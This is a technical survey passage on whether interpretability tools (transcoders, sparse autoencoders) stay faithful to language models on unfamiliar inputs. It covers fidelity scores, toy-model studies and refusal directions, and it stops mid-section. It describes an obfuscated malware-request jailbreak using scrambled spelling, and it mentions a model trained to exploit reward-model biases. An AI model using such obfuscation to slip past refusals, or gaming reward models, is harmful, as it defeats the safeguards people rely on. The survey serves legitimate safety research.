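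Testing can still measure how often the search succeeds. Priya and colleagues used assembly generated from about 2.16 million lines of C. When they supplied the exact type of every function's arguments and result, DeCompCert reconstructed all 3,173 test cases. Without that information, it reconstructed 1,874 of 3,164 (59%) using its own inferences. Adding suggestions from other sources, including the commercial tool IDA, raised this to 76%, and further improvements with longer searches raised it to 82%. These percentages are sample estimates and could be lower on other kinds of program, but the proof applies to each accepted reconstruction, however unusual the program.

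The guarantee covers only the defined behaviour of the reconstructed C, so exact equivalence holds only if that C has no undefined operations, such as the 48-place shift in `is_fatal`. The proof does not cover the component that reads the assembly text, so an error there could still produce a wrong result. DeCompCert also accepts only code that CompCert generated for 64-bit ARM processors, which excludes nearly all malware. An attacker can evade it by using a different compiler, but the analyst will then get no certified C and will know to look for another method.

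## A transcoder scored on pretraining text and then given an obfuscated request

DeCompCert can reject a bad reconstruction because its developers have proved what its validators accept. Researchers have no such proof for the transcoders they fit to large language models, so they rely on scores from sample text. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published good scores for their cross-layer transcoders, but also a prompt on which the method explained almost nothing.

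### Training and splicing

They trained transcoders for two models: a small research model with 18 layers, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In each layer, the transcoder reads the same activations x as the MLP and predicts the MLP's output y. For layer ℓ, the feature activations a and the prediction ŷ are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ a_1 + W_dec,2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

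JumpReLU turns any value below a threshold into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In the second line, features from every layer up to ℓ contribute to the prediction. Training minimises

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c ‖w_i‖ a_i),

where w_i contains all the decoder weights of feature i, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The first term is the squared error, added up over layers. The second is the sparsity penalty. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty comes close to counting the active features, however strongly each one fires.

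To run the replacement, Ameisen and colleagues compute the transcoder's features at the input to each MLP and overwrite the MLP's output with ŷ, so errors in earlier layers carry over to later ones. Bushnaq and colleagues call this an error-propagating evaluation. In a clean-input evaluation, each layer of the transcoder receives the original model's activations instead. The two evaluations would give similar results for a copy that reproduced every MLP's computation exactly.

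### What the 50% score counts

The 18-layer model's 50% top-token agreement was measured with errors allowed to propagate. The test prompts were short sequences from the Pile, a large public collection of text, with the books removed. A published sample includes patent prose, where the model has to complete "the optical fiber 104 is optically" with "coupled", and film dialogue, where it has to complete "Good" with "luck".

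The filter kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out two groups that matter for safety. The first is every token the original gets wrong, so the score doesn't measure whether the copy makes the same mistakes. The second is every token the original predicts with at least 80% confidence. A chat model often assigns a probability close to 1 to the first words of a refusal, so the filter would drop the opening words of many refusals even from a test set full of chats. The filter also can't be applied to a new chatbot question, because it needs a recorded next token to check the prediction against.

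Larger transcoders scored higher, and cross-layer transcoders beat a set of separate per-layer ones. These comparisons are probably sound for text like the Pile.

### Error nodes

A replacement model that disagrees with the original on half of the test tokens is unreliable for explaining any single answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore explain the original's answer to each prompt with a local replacement model, which adds back the transcoder's errors on that prompt as corrections. It also reuses the attention patterns and the factors for rescaling activations from the original's run on the prompt.

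The researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows which features influenced other features and the output on that prompt. Each correction appears as an error node, which influences later features but has no inputs and can't be interpreted. The more of the influence comes from error nodes, the less of the computation the transcoder has explained.

Two scores summarise this. The completeness score is the share of nodes' direct inputs that comes from features or prompt tokens, with influential nodes weighted more heavily. The stricter replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces all the way back to the prompt's tokens rather than to an error node.

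Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for a prompt about the US patent office, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37.

The two measures differ because unexplained influence accumulates with each step of a path. On another prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. If 0.80 of the influence is explained at each step, then 0.80^2.3, or about 0.60, is explained over the whole path. For the per-layer transcoders, the same calculation gives 0.78^3.7, or about 0.40. Both results are close to the reported replacement scores, although the path lengths come from a different prompt.

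The researchers averaged scores over only 260 prompts from the Pile because graphs take a lot of computation. A random sample of that size has a 7% chance of missing a type of prompt that makes up 1 in 100, and a 77% chance of missing one that makes up 1 in 1,000.

### Perturbing both models

Ameisen and colleagues tested mechanistic faithfulness by changing the activations at one token position in both the original model and the local replacement, then comparing the effects on later layers. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

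Cosine similarity is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. A value of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. Even if the replacement's response were scaled to the best possible size, an error of 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, would remain, so nearly all of the reported 0.4 is an error of direction. Over further layers the direction gradually gets worse, and the size of the response can become badly wrong. The researchers suspect that holding the rescaling factors constant causes much of the error in size.

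This test is more informative about unusual inputs than the 50% score is. An unfamiliar prompt produces different activations from a familiar one, so a copy that responds wrongly to differences will diverge from the original as prompts become less familiar. Top-token agreement rose with the number of features, but the largest transcoders did slightly worse under perturbation, so choosing a transcoder by top-token agreement could mean choosing a slightly less faithful copy.

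In a second, more encouraging test, the researchers switched off each feature in the graph on 20 prompts and measured the change in the features downstream. The graph's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. But part of this agreement comes from the method. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost certain to match the graph, so only the indirect effects really test it.

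### The obfuscated request

Ameisen and colleagues also describe an attempted jailbreak, a prompt meant to get a model to do something it has been trained to refuse. The user asked for malware in a message with irregular capitals and scrambled letters, and the model refused. Features related to refusal were active where the model's reply begins. When the researchers tried to trace the causes of these features, almost all the nodes on the obfuscated tokens were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

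They do not name the model beside this example. It was almost certainly Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the prompt has a chat format and the model refused, whereas the 18-layer model had no training beyond pretraining. In that case the 50% score and the failed explanation come from different models with different transcoders:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
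| Tokens used to train it | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Type of training data | pretraining text only | pretraining and finetuning data |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Evidence it provides here | 50% top-token agreement | the obfuscated request (by inference) |

The example therefore shows a failure to explain the model's behavior, and Ameisen and colleagues don't report how often similar prompts cause this failure. It doesn't show a 50% score falling on a harmful prompt. It also doesn't show that a replacement model would have written the malware, because the paper doesn't report what the replacement did without its corrections.

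Still, the failure matters for safety, because the transcoder could not show why the model refused. The model may have decoded the scrambled request and refused because it was harmful, or it may have refused because the text was scrambled. In the second case, a harmful request that was disguised less obviously might get through.

Ameisen and colleagues attribute the failure to the prompt being "rather out-of-distribution relative to typical prompts". If the model was Haiku, the strange spelling is a more likely cause than the chat format, because Haiku's transcoder was trained on finetuning data, which for a chat model normally includes conversations.

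An experiment in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that a new format alone need not make a transcoder fail. The researchers studied a model that others had trained to exploit biases in reward models, which grade a model's answers during training. They trained the transcoder for this model only on pretraining data, which included invented documents describing the biases but no chat-formatted text.

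One feature represented the biases. It was active on all 100 short chat prompts, but on only 1 of the 100 when the researchers removed the chat formatting. Suppressing this and related features cut the chance of one biased behaviour, ending a poem with an unrequested verse about the poem itself, from about 48% to 12%. The transcoder's features thus influenced the model's behaviour in a format that was absent from the transcoder's training data, although the concept was present in that data. The transcoder seems to have lacked features for the obfuscated tokens.

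### Why zero training error would not be enough

Training a bigger transcoder until its error is very small would not guarantee that it is accurate on an obfuscated request. Ameisen and colleagues warn that even with zero error on the training distribution, the transcoder could have learned a different function that agrees with the original on all that text but has large errors on other inputs.

They hope that two features of their training reduce this risk. The first is a broad range of text, which leaves fewer kinds of input that the transcoder wasn't trained on. Haiku's transcoder had the broader mix and, if the inference about the model is right, still failed on scrambled words. Adding such words to the training data would probably help, but someone has to think of each gap like this one.

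The second is that the transcoder must match every layer's MLP output as well as the final answer. This rules out many shortcuts, because a copy that reached the right word through a completely different computation would produce the wrong outputs in the middle layers, and training would penalise it.

A cross-layer transcoder can reach an output by a different route from the original model, because its features can write to a late layer without going through the layers in between. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" in the 18-layer model, per-layer transcoders showed a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in the first layer that write directly to the later ones. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does use the longer chain, their transcoder is mechanistically unfaithful here.

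The original model and its replacement can agree at every layer on ordinary prompts. Suppose that on some unusual prompt, another part of the network interrupts the chain halfway. The later Copenhagen signals would weaken in the original, but the replacement's first-layer features would still write to the later layers. Toy models with known wiring can show this kind of divergence directly. For a real language model, Ameisen and colleagues can only check the mechanisms afterwards, using perturbations.

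### Checking one prompt at a time

The error nodes for a strange prompt give much more information about it than an average score does. If a company finds a message in its logs that made its chatbot behave oddly, an analyst can run the original model on the message, build the local replacement, and see how much of the influence on the answer comes from error nodes. If most of it does, the analyst knows not to trust the explanation. This check worked for the obfuscated request, where the gaps in the graph were obvious. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* computes the influence of features, error nodes and input tokens for any prompt, so people outside Anthropic can also run the check on models with trained transcoders.

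The check cannot be done for prompts that nobody has tried, because the corrections come from the original model's activations on each particular prompt. A company could run the check on incoming messages and flag those with unusually large errors, which would take some extra computation per message. That might catch strange prompts as they arrive, but the company would still not know before release how many such prompts exist or what the model would do with them.

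An explanation of one prompt may not hold even for very similar prompts. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small on 100 million tokens of web text, and it reached 59% token accuracy. They then drew a graph for a sentence about a war that lasted "from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. When they varied the starting year, they found that one of the influential features affected the prediction only for years from 1706 to 1714. They suspect that similar features cover other ranges. If so, a graph for 1711 leaves out the features that play the same role for 1750, although the two prompts differ by only two digits.

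A low share of error nodes can also give false reassurance, because the local replacement copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them. Ameisen and colleagues asked a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that a feature marking the correct option led to the answer "B". It did not show how the model had identified that option, because that step depended on attention, and no error node marked the gap.

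Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They chose the prompts themselves, so the figure is not an estimate of the success rate on ordinary prompts, let alone hostile ones.

### Scores on reasoning and agent prompts

More recent studies have scored replacement models on text closer to how people now use language models. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. They replaced each of its MLPs with the corresponding MLP of an earlier model without reasoning training, plus a small transcoder trained to supply the difference.

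They trained the transcoders on 50,000 reasoning transcripts from another model and scored the replacement on 5 million tokens written by the target model. The replacement's top token differed from the target's at 13.6% of positions with the sparsest transcoders and 9.2% with the densest. These figures are much better than a 50% match, but the task was much easier. The test included many tokens that were easy to predict, and even with the earlier MLPs and no transcoders, the top tokens differed at only 28.5% of positions.

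Hu and colleagues also had the replacement write its own answers to mathematics and science questions, at lengths of about 4,000 to 13,000 tokens. It typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy that the reasoning training had added. This is a stricter test than comparing one token at a time, because each token the replacement writes becomes part of its own input, and an early mistake can lead it into text that the target would never have produced. The result shows that fidelity can hold up over long stretches of self-generated text, though the questions came from standard benchmarks.

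The 98.7% agreement in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* comes from prompts for an AI agent that extracts facts about its user, decides how to update its store of them, and later answers questions from that store. Each prompt follows a fixed template and stops just before the answer. For the update step, the answer is one of four words: add, update, delete or none. A replacement model can score well on such a narrow choice without matching the original model in free conversation.

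This high score did not guarantee that the researchers could find the mechanisms. In the same 0.6-billion-parameter model, they found features that affected the update decision but detected no causal effect from the features they had traced for extracting facts or answering questions.

The study does contain some evidence that features learned from successes are informative about ordinary failures. The researchers traced their circuits only on cases the model had handled correctly, then used differences between these circuits to identify which step was responsible for an agent's wrong answer. They were right 76.2% of the time, compared with 73.1% for a language model that read the agent's records. Neither this study nor the one by Hu and colleagues scored its replacement on prompts written to make it fail.

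## Small models built to test whether agreement carries over to new inputs

Researchers can check a replacement's mechanism directly if the original is a small model, because they can pick a task whose solution they know or set the weights by hand. They can also decide exactly which inputs count as new. Three studies have used small models to find out when a replacement that matches the original on familiar inputs gives different answers on new ones, or reaches the same answers by a different mechanism.

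### Matching brackets

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on strings of balanced brackets. They then simplified one part of each network and compared the simplified version with the original on several kinds of new string.

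The strings used 20 types of bracket. Each opening bracket needs a closing bracket of the same type, and the most recently opened bracket must close first, so `([])` is allowed and `([)]` is not. The nesting depth at any point is the number of brackets still open, and the training strings went no deeper than 10. A string's structure is its pattern of opening and closing brackets regardless of type, so `(){}` and `[]()` have the same structure.

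The researchers trained on 200,000 strings and scored the networks on test sets of 20,000 strings each. The examples below use only three bracket types and a maximum training depth of two:

| Set | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training | | `(){}` |
| Familiar structure | The bracket types | `[]()` |
| Unseen structure | The pattern of opening and closing | `{[]}({})` |
| Unseen depth | The depth of nesting | `[[]([])]` |

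The networks had to predict closing brackets that came at least 10 positions after their opening brackets. The original models were perfect on familiar structures, nearly perfect on unseen ones, and right about 75% of the time on unseen depths.

To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. These networks had two layers, and the attention in the first layer seemed to work out the depth at each position. In the second layer, each position i has a query q_i and each position j up to that point has a key k_j, both of them vectors of 32 numbers. The share of its attention that position i gives to position j is

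exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m).

Queries match keys of the same depth best, so most of the attention goes to the bracket that needs closing. Other researchers had already written a very similar bracket-matching algorithm for transformers by hand.

Friedman and colleagues simplified this second attention layer in three ways. In the first, they took the keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and kept only the few directions along which these varied most. In the second, they sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each with the centre of its cluster. The third, one-hot attention, gives all of a position's attention to the highest-scoring key and needs no data.

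With four of the 32 dimensions left, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar structures. Its predictions differed considerably on unseen structures, which the original handled almost perfectly. Clustering produced a similar gap. An analyst who had checked only familiar structures would have concluded that a few directions explained the attention, and would have underestimated how well the original handles new structures.

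This seems to happen because the strongest directions carry only coarse information. One of them encodes whether the depth is odd or even, which narrows the search for a closing bracket's partner because the two always have the same parity. That may be enough in a short string with few candidates. On unseen structures, the simplified networks tended to pick a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one, as one would expect if they had kept the parity but lost the exact depth. A version with eight dimensions did poorly at the unseen depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

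The familiar structures were an unusually easy test. The longest string in that set was only 30 brackets long, because long structures almost never repeat. Ten brackets can form 42 balanced structures, while 40 can form about 6.6 billion, or slightly fewer with the depth limit. When Friedman and colleagues drew new strings at random from the training distribution, almost all had unseen structures, and the results were nearly identical to those on long unseen structures. A random sample of ordinary strings would therefore have exposed the failure on new structures. It could not have tested the unseen depths, because the training distribution contains no strings nested 11 deep.

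One-hot attention matched the original model on every test set except unseen depths, where it did slightly better. At great depths, the original sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention but gave other brackets enough to get the answer wrong. One-hot attention gives those other brackets no weight, so an analyst relying on it would overestimate the original's accuracy. One-hot attention had matched the original on unseen structures, so a match on one kind of new input did not guarantee a match on another.

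### Completing code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment on computer code, using networks with four layers of four attention heads each. They trained the networks to predict the next character in about 202,000 Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. They tested them on Java functions with deeper nesting and on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one head at a time and measured how often the simplified network agreed with the original on characters the original had predicted correctly.

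Agreement was lower on the unfamiliar languages than on Java, however many dimensions the researchers kept. Deeper nesting in Java made no noticeable difference. They suggest that in code written by people, the surrounding text also gives clues about which bracket comes next, so damage to one mechanism matters less.

The gap was also larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function than for whitespace and Java keywords. In the worst case, cutting one head from 64 dimensions to 16 reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language. That head appeared to be part of an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it.

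Friedman and colleagues describe such predictions as more "algorithmic", because the network has to use one particular piece of information in a precise way. It can predict a space, by contrast, from many nearby clues. If safety-relevant behaviour depends on such precise mechanisms, an average over all characters or tokens will understate how much fidelity is lost on that behaviour.

Results were more reassuring on a third task, in which networks translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of commands. One test used the verb "jump" in combinations absent from training, and the simplified networks agreed with the original as well on these as on familiar instructions. Other researchers had found that networks which generalise well on this task represent "jump" much like other verbs, so a simplification fitted to those verbs would also be faithful for "jump". On a separate test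 with outputs longer than any in training, there was a small but consistent gap.

The researchers offer two explanations for the gaps. First, the simplifications were fitted to a narrow set of inputs. If no string is deeper than 10, dropping a direction that only separates depth 11 from depth 13 doesn't worsen the fit. Adding deeper strings might fix this. Second, a feature can be important for new inputs but account for little of the variation in the activations. A method that keeps only the directions with the most variation could then drop the feature even if the data included examples where it matters.

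### A transcoder that memorises an input

A transcoder can diverge from the original model even when the training data contains everything it needs to learn the right computation. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), from Anthropic, gives a small example. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and asks readers to treat it like early results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

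The original network computes the absolute value of each entry in its input:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Each entry of a training input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs learns almost exactly the two features per entry that the original uses.

Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), recur in the training data. With p making up just 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an additional feature that contributes

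p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output, where λ and b are learned constants. This "datapoint feature" recognises p and outputs p, which is the right answer because p has no negative entries. The ordinary features for the first three entries shifted so that they no longer fired on p. The original network has no special treatment for p, so the transcoder had memorised something that the original had not.

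Memorising p lowers the sparsity penalty, because the ordinary solution needs three active features on p and the memorised one needs one. If p makes up 5% of the data, memorising it reduces the average number of active features per input by 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, with no loss of accuracy on p. Olah found that the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty determined whether datapoint features formed.

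The transcoder makes errors on inputs close to p. Suppose that λ is 1, b is 2, and no other feature is active. On p itself, the feature's activation is 3 − 2 = 1 and the output is correct. If the first entry drops to 0.9, the original returns (0.9, 1, 1) in its first three entries, but the feature's activation also drops to 0.9, so the transcoder returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). A fidelity test could include p thousands of times without finding this error, and inputs close to p but not equal to it are rare in the training data. In a language model, text that recurs word for word across the web would be a natural place to look for such features.

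### Matching one step at a time

Like Ameisen and colleagues, Olah argues that having to match every layer limits how far a transcoder can diverge from the original model. Each per-layer transcoder has to predict the original's activations after a single nonlinear step. Many sorting algorithms return the same sorted list, but two that also held the same contents in memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm.

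This is a good argument, but it allows differences within a step, as with p, where one feature replaces three. It also assumes that each step starts from the state the previous step produced. Cross-layer transcoders relax that assumption. In the analogy, a cross-layer transcoder has to reproduce the contents of memory after every step, but it may compute some of them from the original unsorted list.

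To prevent differences within a step, Olah proposes comparing Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three entries at p, the original's Jacobian and that of the example transcoder are:

```
Original      Transcoder
1  0  0       1  1  1
0  1  0       1  1  1
0  0  1       1  1  1
```

The outputs at p are identical, but the Jacobians have a cosine similarity of only 0.58. Olah proposes Jacobian matching, which adds the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss. Computing full Jacobians for a large layer would take a lot of computation, so the method multiplies both by the same random vector and compares the results, which gives the same measure on average. In the toy model, Jacobian matching essentially removed the datapoint feature, but some of the ordinary features remained slightly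 distorted.

Olah points out two problems. A transcoder might satisfy the new penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active, which would change the Jacobian without contributing much to the output. In a real network, a single concept may also be spread over 10 neurons that represent other things too. The Jacobian would then have one large component that matters and perhaps nine small ones that don't, so matching it perfectly would mean copying noise. The comparison also covers only small changes around the inputs in the training sample, and a layer may respond differently elsewhere.

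### Two steps rewritten as one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), by Lange and colleagues, tests what happens when features can write to later layers. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer computes

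e = ReLU(a − b − 1),  f = ReLU(b − a − 1),
g = ReLU(c − d − 1),  h = ReLU(d − c − 1),

and the second layer computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

One of e and f equals 1 if a and b differ, and one of g and h equals 1 if c and d differ. The final output i is 1 only when a differs from b and c differs from d.

The researchers trained transcoders on all 16 possible inputs. The per-layer transcoders learned the two steps, and the second step read only from e, f, g and h, as it does in the original. The cross-layer transcoder also reproduced both layers perfectly, but with enough sparsity pressure it replaced the two-step calculation with a lookup table and used no features in the second layer. Four of its first-layer features each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. Four more handled the cases in which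 one of the XORs was false.

*How far can observation take us*, a discussion of similar small networks, calls a circuit "observationally faithful" if it gives the same output as the full model on every input in some domain. The lookup table meets that standard on all 16 inputs, yet anyone reading its features would misunderstand how the network works.

Lange and colleagues trace the shortcut to how the training penalty treats a feature's decoder weights. The weights for all the layers a feature writes to are combined into one vector, and the penalty increases with the vector's length. Writing equally strongly to four layers therefore incurs only twice the penalty of writing to one, because the length grows with the square root of the number of layers. Once a first-layer feature is active, having it write to the second layer as well adds less to the penalty than activating a separate feature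 there.

### Objections to the Boolean study

In the forum discussion of the study, one commenter asked for inputs on which the transcoder and the original give clearly different outputs, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. The commenter cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions about new inputs. Lange found the idea interesting but replied that faithfulness is a stronger claim than agreement on new inputs. Two programs can use different methods and still multiply every pair of numbers correctly, so comparing their answers would not reveal the difference.

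A simplified lookup table, easier to analyse than the trained transcoder, shows what the commenter's test might find. It adds up four terms of the form

ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3),

one for each choice of signs. This sum equals i on all 16 inputs. It also equals i whenever the four values lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so agreement on 16 points extends to infinitely many others. But at a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the original gives 1 and the lookup table gives 0. How far the agreement extends depends on the two formulas, and nobody could have worked it out from the perfect score on the 16 inputs.

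Perturbing the network reveals the difference between the original and the lookup table, even on ordinary inputs. If a researcher sets e, f, g and h to zero when the correct answer is true, the original's output falls to 0. The lookup table still outputs 1 because it doesn't use those values. Ameisen and colleagues suspected this divergence in their Copenhagen example but could not confirm it.

Another commenter noted that one layer is enough to compute this function, and asked whether it matters that the transcoder uses one. Lange replied that a transcoder is meant to show how the original solved the task, and the original used two steps. That is right for someone who wants to know how the network works, but it doesn't answer the first commenter's question about behaviour.

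The example is also very small. With two pairs of inputs, a lookup table needs only four entries for the true cases, about as many as the original's five neurons. With 10 pairs, the table would need 1,024 entries, while the two-step circuit would need 21 neurons. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts may be infeasible for larger problems, which would make a transcoder more likely to learn the real steps.

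They suggest penalizing a feature separately for each layer it writes to, so that writing to four layers incurs four times the penalty of writing to one. They had not tried this, but a commenter who had tried it on Qwen 3, a family of open-weight language models, saw little difference in how active features were distributed across layers. The experiment was informal, but it suggests that the form of the penalty may be only part of the explanation.

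### What causes the gap

The examples differ in what makes the copy diverge and in which test would reveal it:

| Small model | Source of the difference | A test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets, four dimensions | Directions chosen from training strings | A random sample of ordinary strings |
| Brackets, one-hot attention | An assumption about attention, made without data | Strings with deeper nesting |
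| Absolute values | The sparsity penalty, combined with a repeated input | Slightly altered versions of the repeated input |
| Boolean function | A penalty that makes it cheap to write to later layers | Switching off the results of the first step |

Better training data might have helped with the bracket projections. It could not have changed one-hot attention, which uses no data, or helped in the Boolean study, whose training set already contained every valid input. In the Boolean study, two solutions had the same error and the penalty favoured the wrong one. Memorisation in the absolute-value transcoder required both repeating p and rewarding sparsity.

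The choice of test inputs determined whether a score would show these differences, but it did not cause any of them. The bracket projections were the easiest case to fix, because the researchers only had to sample the training distribution fairly. For the Boolean network, even testing every valid input revealed no difference, and the difference was visible only inside the network.

Only Friedman and colleagues measured how often a copy's predictions differed from the original's on new inputs. The other two studies showed that the copies compute their answers differently. A different computation makes failures on new inputs more likely but not inevitable, since the lookup table still agreed with the original between −1 and 1.

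### From toy models to large ones

The numbers from the bracket experiments do not apply to transcoders for large language models. Friedman and colleagues simplified attention, which transcoders leave unchanged, and kept as few as four dimensions, while a large transcoder has millions of features. They also simplified only one component at a time, whereas errors build up across the layers of a full replacement model. The mechanisms that Olah and Lange's team describe are more likely to carry over, because large transcoders are also trained with sparsity penalties on web text full of repetition.

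Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested transcoders on a model between a toy and a real language model. They trained a five-layer network on simple children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at once. Most of these neurons have a clear meaning, and each adds a known vector to the MLP's output, so the researchers could check whether a transcoder had found those vectors. The transcoder had as many features as the MLP had neurons, with the same number active at once.

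The transcoder's normalised squared error was only 0.01. Its closest match to each true output vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.709, or an angle of about 45 degrees. Random vectors would score about 0.24, so the transcoder learned much of the real structure, but far less than an error of 1% would suggest. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer had an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.465. Korznikov and colleagues think the transcoder did better because it had to imitate a computation instead of only rebuilding its result. This supports Olah's view that this kind of training limits divergence.

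For real language models, researchers can compare Jacobians without knowing the true features. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues did this in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* for the 18-layer model from *Circuit Tracing*. They found that agreement appeared to get worse as transcoders got larger, which fits the slightly worse perturbation results of that model's largest transcoders. They also describe transcoder features for addition that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for 6 + 9 ending in 5. They propose replacing each MLP with a set of linear transformations, only a few of them active at once, and found that this replacement's Jacobians agreed better with the original MLP's than the transcoders' did.

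Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured a Jacobian similarity of about 0.3 in one layer of Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 4B. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely matched single neurons in the original MLP. The other features alone reached only about 0.05.

Sparse transcoders cannot score close to 1 on this measure, so 0.3 is not as poor a result as it sounds. With 64 active features, a transcoder can respond to changes in at most 64 independent directions. If the original layer responded equally to all 2,560 directions of its input, the highest possible score would be √(64/2560), or about 0.16. Real layers respond more to some directions than others, which raises the maximum by an unknown amount. There still seems to be room for improvement, because keeping only the MLP's most active neurons matched or beat the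 transcoder in late layers.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In a dictionary of about a million features, only 22,000 had a close match in the other transcoder. Features that change from one training run to the next are unlikely to be part of the original model's mechanism, and two copies that share so few features could easily disagree on unfamiliar text. But some features capture real mechanisms. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of 87 features related to addition cut accuracy on sums from 94.3% to 30.6%. Switching off the addition neurons themselves cut it only slightly further, to 23.6%.

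There is also some evidence that cross-layer transcoders skip steps in real models. When Lange and colleagues trained one on GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained the same way did not have this imbalance. Shabalin and Piotrowski found, in two other cross-layer transcoders, that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the original model. They call this evidence preliminary.

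Lange and colleagues also compared the two kinds of transcoder on a sentence from the MIT licence, a software licence that appears in many code repositories. Gemma 2 2B correctly continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The cross-layer transcoder suggested that the model had simply memorised the text. The per-layer transcoders suggested that general features for lists of present-tense verbs also contributed, and that memorisation supplied the particular word.

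The two accounts can be tested on a licence the model has never seen, where memory alone should help little but general grammatical features should still work. The researchers wrote an imaginary licence and found that the same verb features were active. Suppressing them changed the predicted verbs from forms like "publish" to forms like "publishing", much as it had changed "sell" to "selling" in the real licence. This supports the per-layer account, although the researchers caution that without knowing the model's true computation, they can't rule out that the cross-layer transcoder was right about the original sentence. Lange also reported in the forum discussion that cross-layer transcoders fail on memorised sequences, which is surprising because they tend to build lookup tables. The team couldn't explain the failure.

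## A refusal direction missed by a dictionary trained on web text

Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features, so researchers can't check a dictionary against them as they can with a toy model. For a few behaviours, though, they have found an important direction without using a dictionary, and they can test how well a dictionary reconstructs it. One such direction controls whether a chat model refuses a request. In 2024, four researchers used it to compare two SAEs trained on different text. They tested one small model, with one SAE for each kind of text, but later studies have tested parts of their result on larger models.

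### Two SAEs for the same layer

The researchers trained both SAEs on activations from the middle of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a 24-layer model with half a billion parameters. One SAE learned from the Pile and the other from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with chatbots. Each had 32,768 features and learned from 400 million tokens, and all other settings were the same. The researchers put the Pile text into Qwen's chat format, as if a user had typed it, so a lack of chat formatting can't explain the differences between the SAEs.

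They scored both SAEs on 20 passages of 2,048 tokens from each source:

| | Web-text SAE | Chat SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered on chat logs | 95.07% | 96.18% |
| Variance explained on chat logs | 75.42% | 81.16% |
| Loss added on chat logs | 0.502 nats | 0.390 nats |
| Active features per token on chat logs | 75 | 57 |
| Loss recovered on web text | 97.11% | 93.66% |
| Variance explained on web text | 80.81% | 74.15% |

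On chat logs, the two SAEs are only 1.1 percentage points apart in loss recovered. Zeroing the activations adds about 10 nats to the loss here, so each point equals about a tenth of a nat. The web-text SAE added 29% more loss than the chat SAE did, even though it used more features per token.

Researchers often report an SAE's scores only on text like its training data. Measured this way, the web-text SAE looks slightly better, scoring 97.11% on web text while the chat SAE scores 96.18% on chats. Someone choosing an SAE to study refusals could not have told from these scores that the web-text SAE misses the refusal direction.

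### Rebuilding the refusal direction

The refusal direction is the average difference between a model's activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones:

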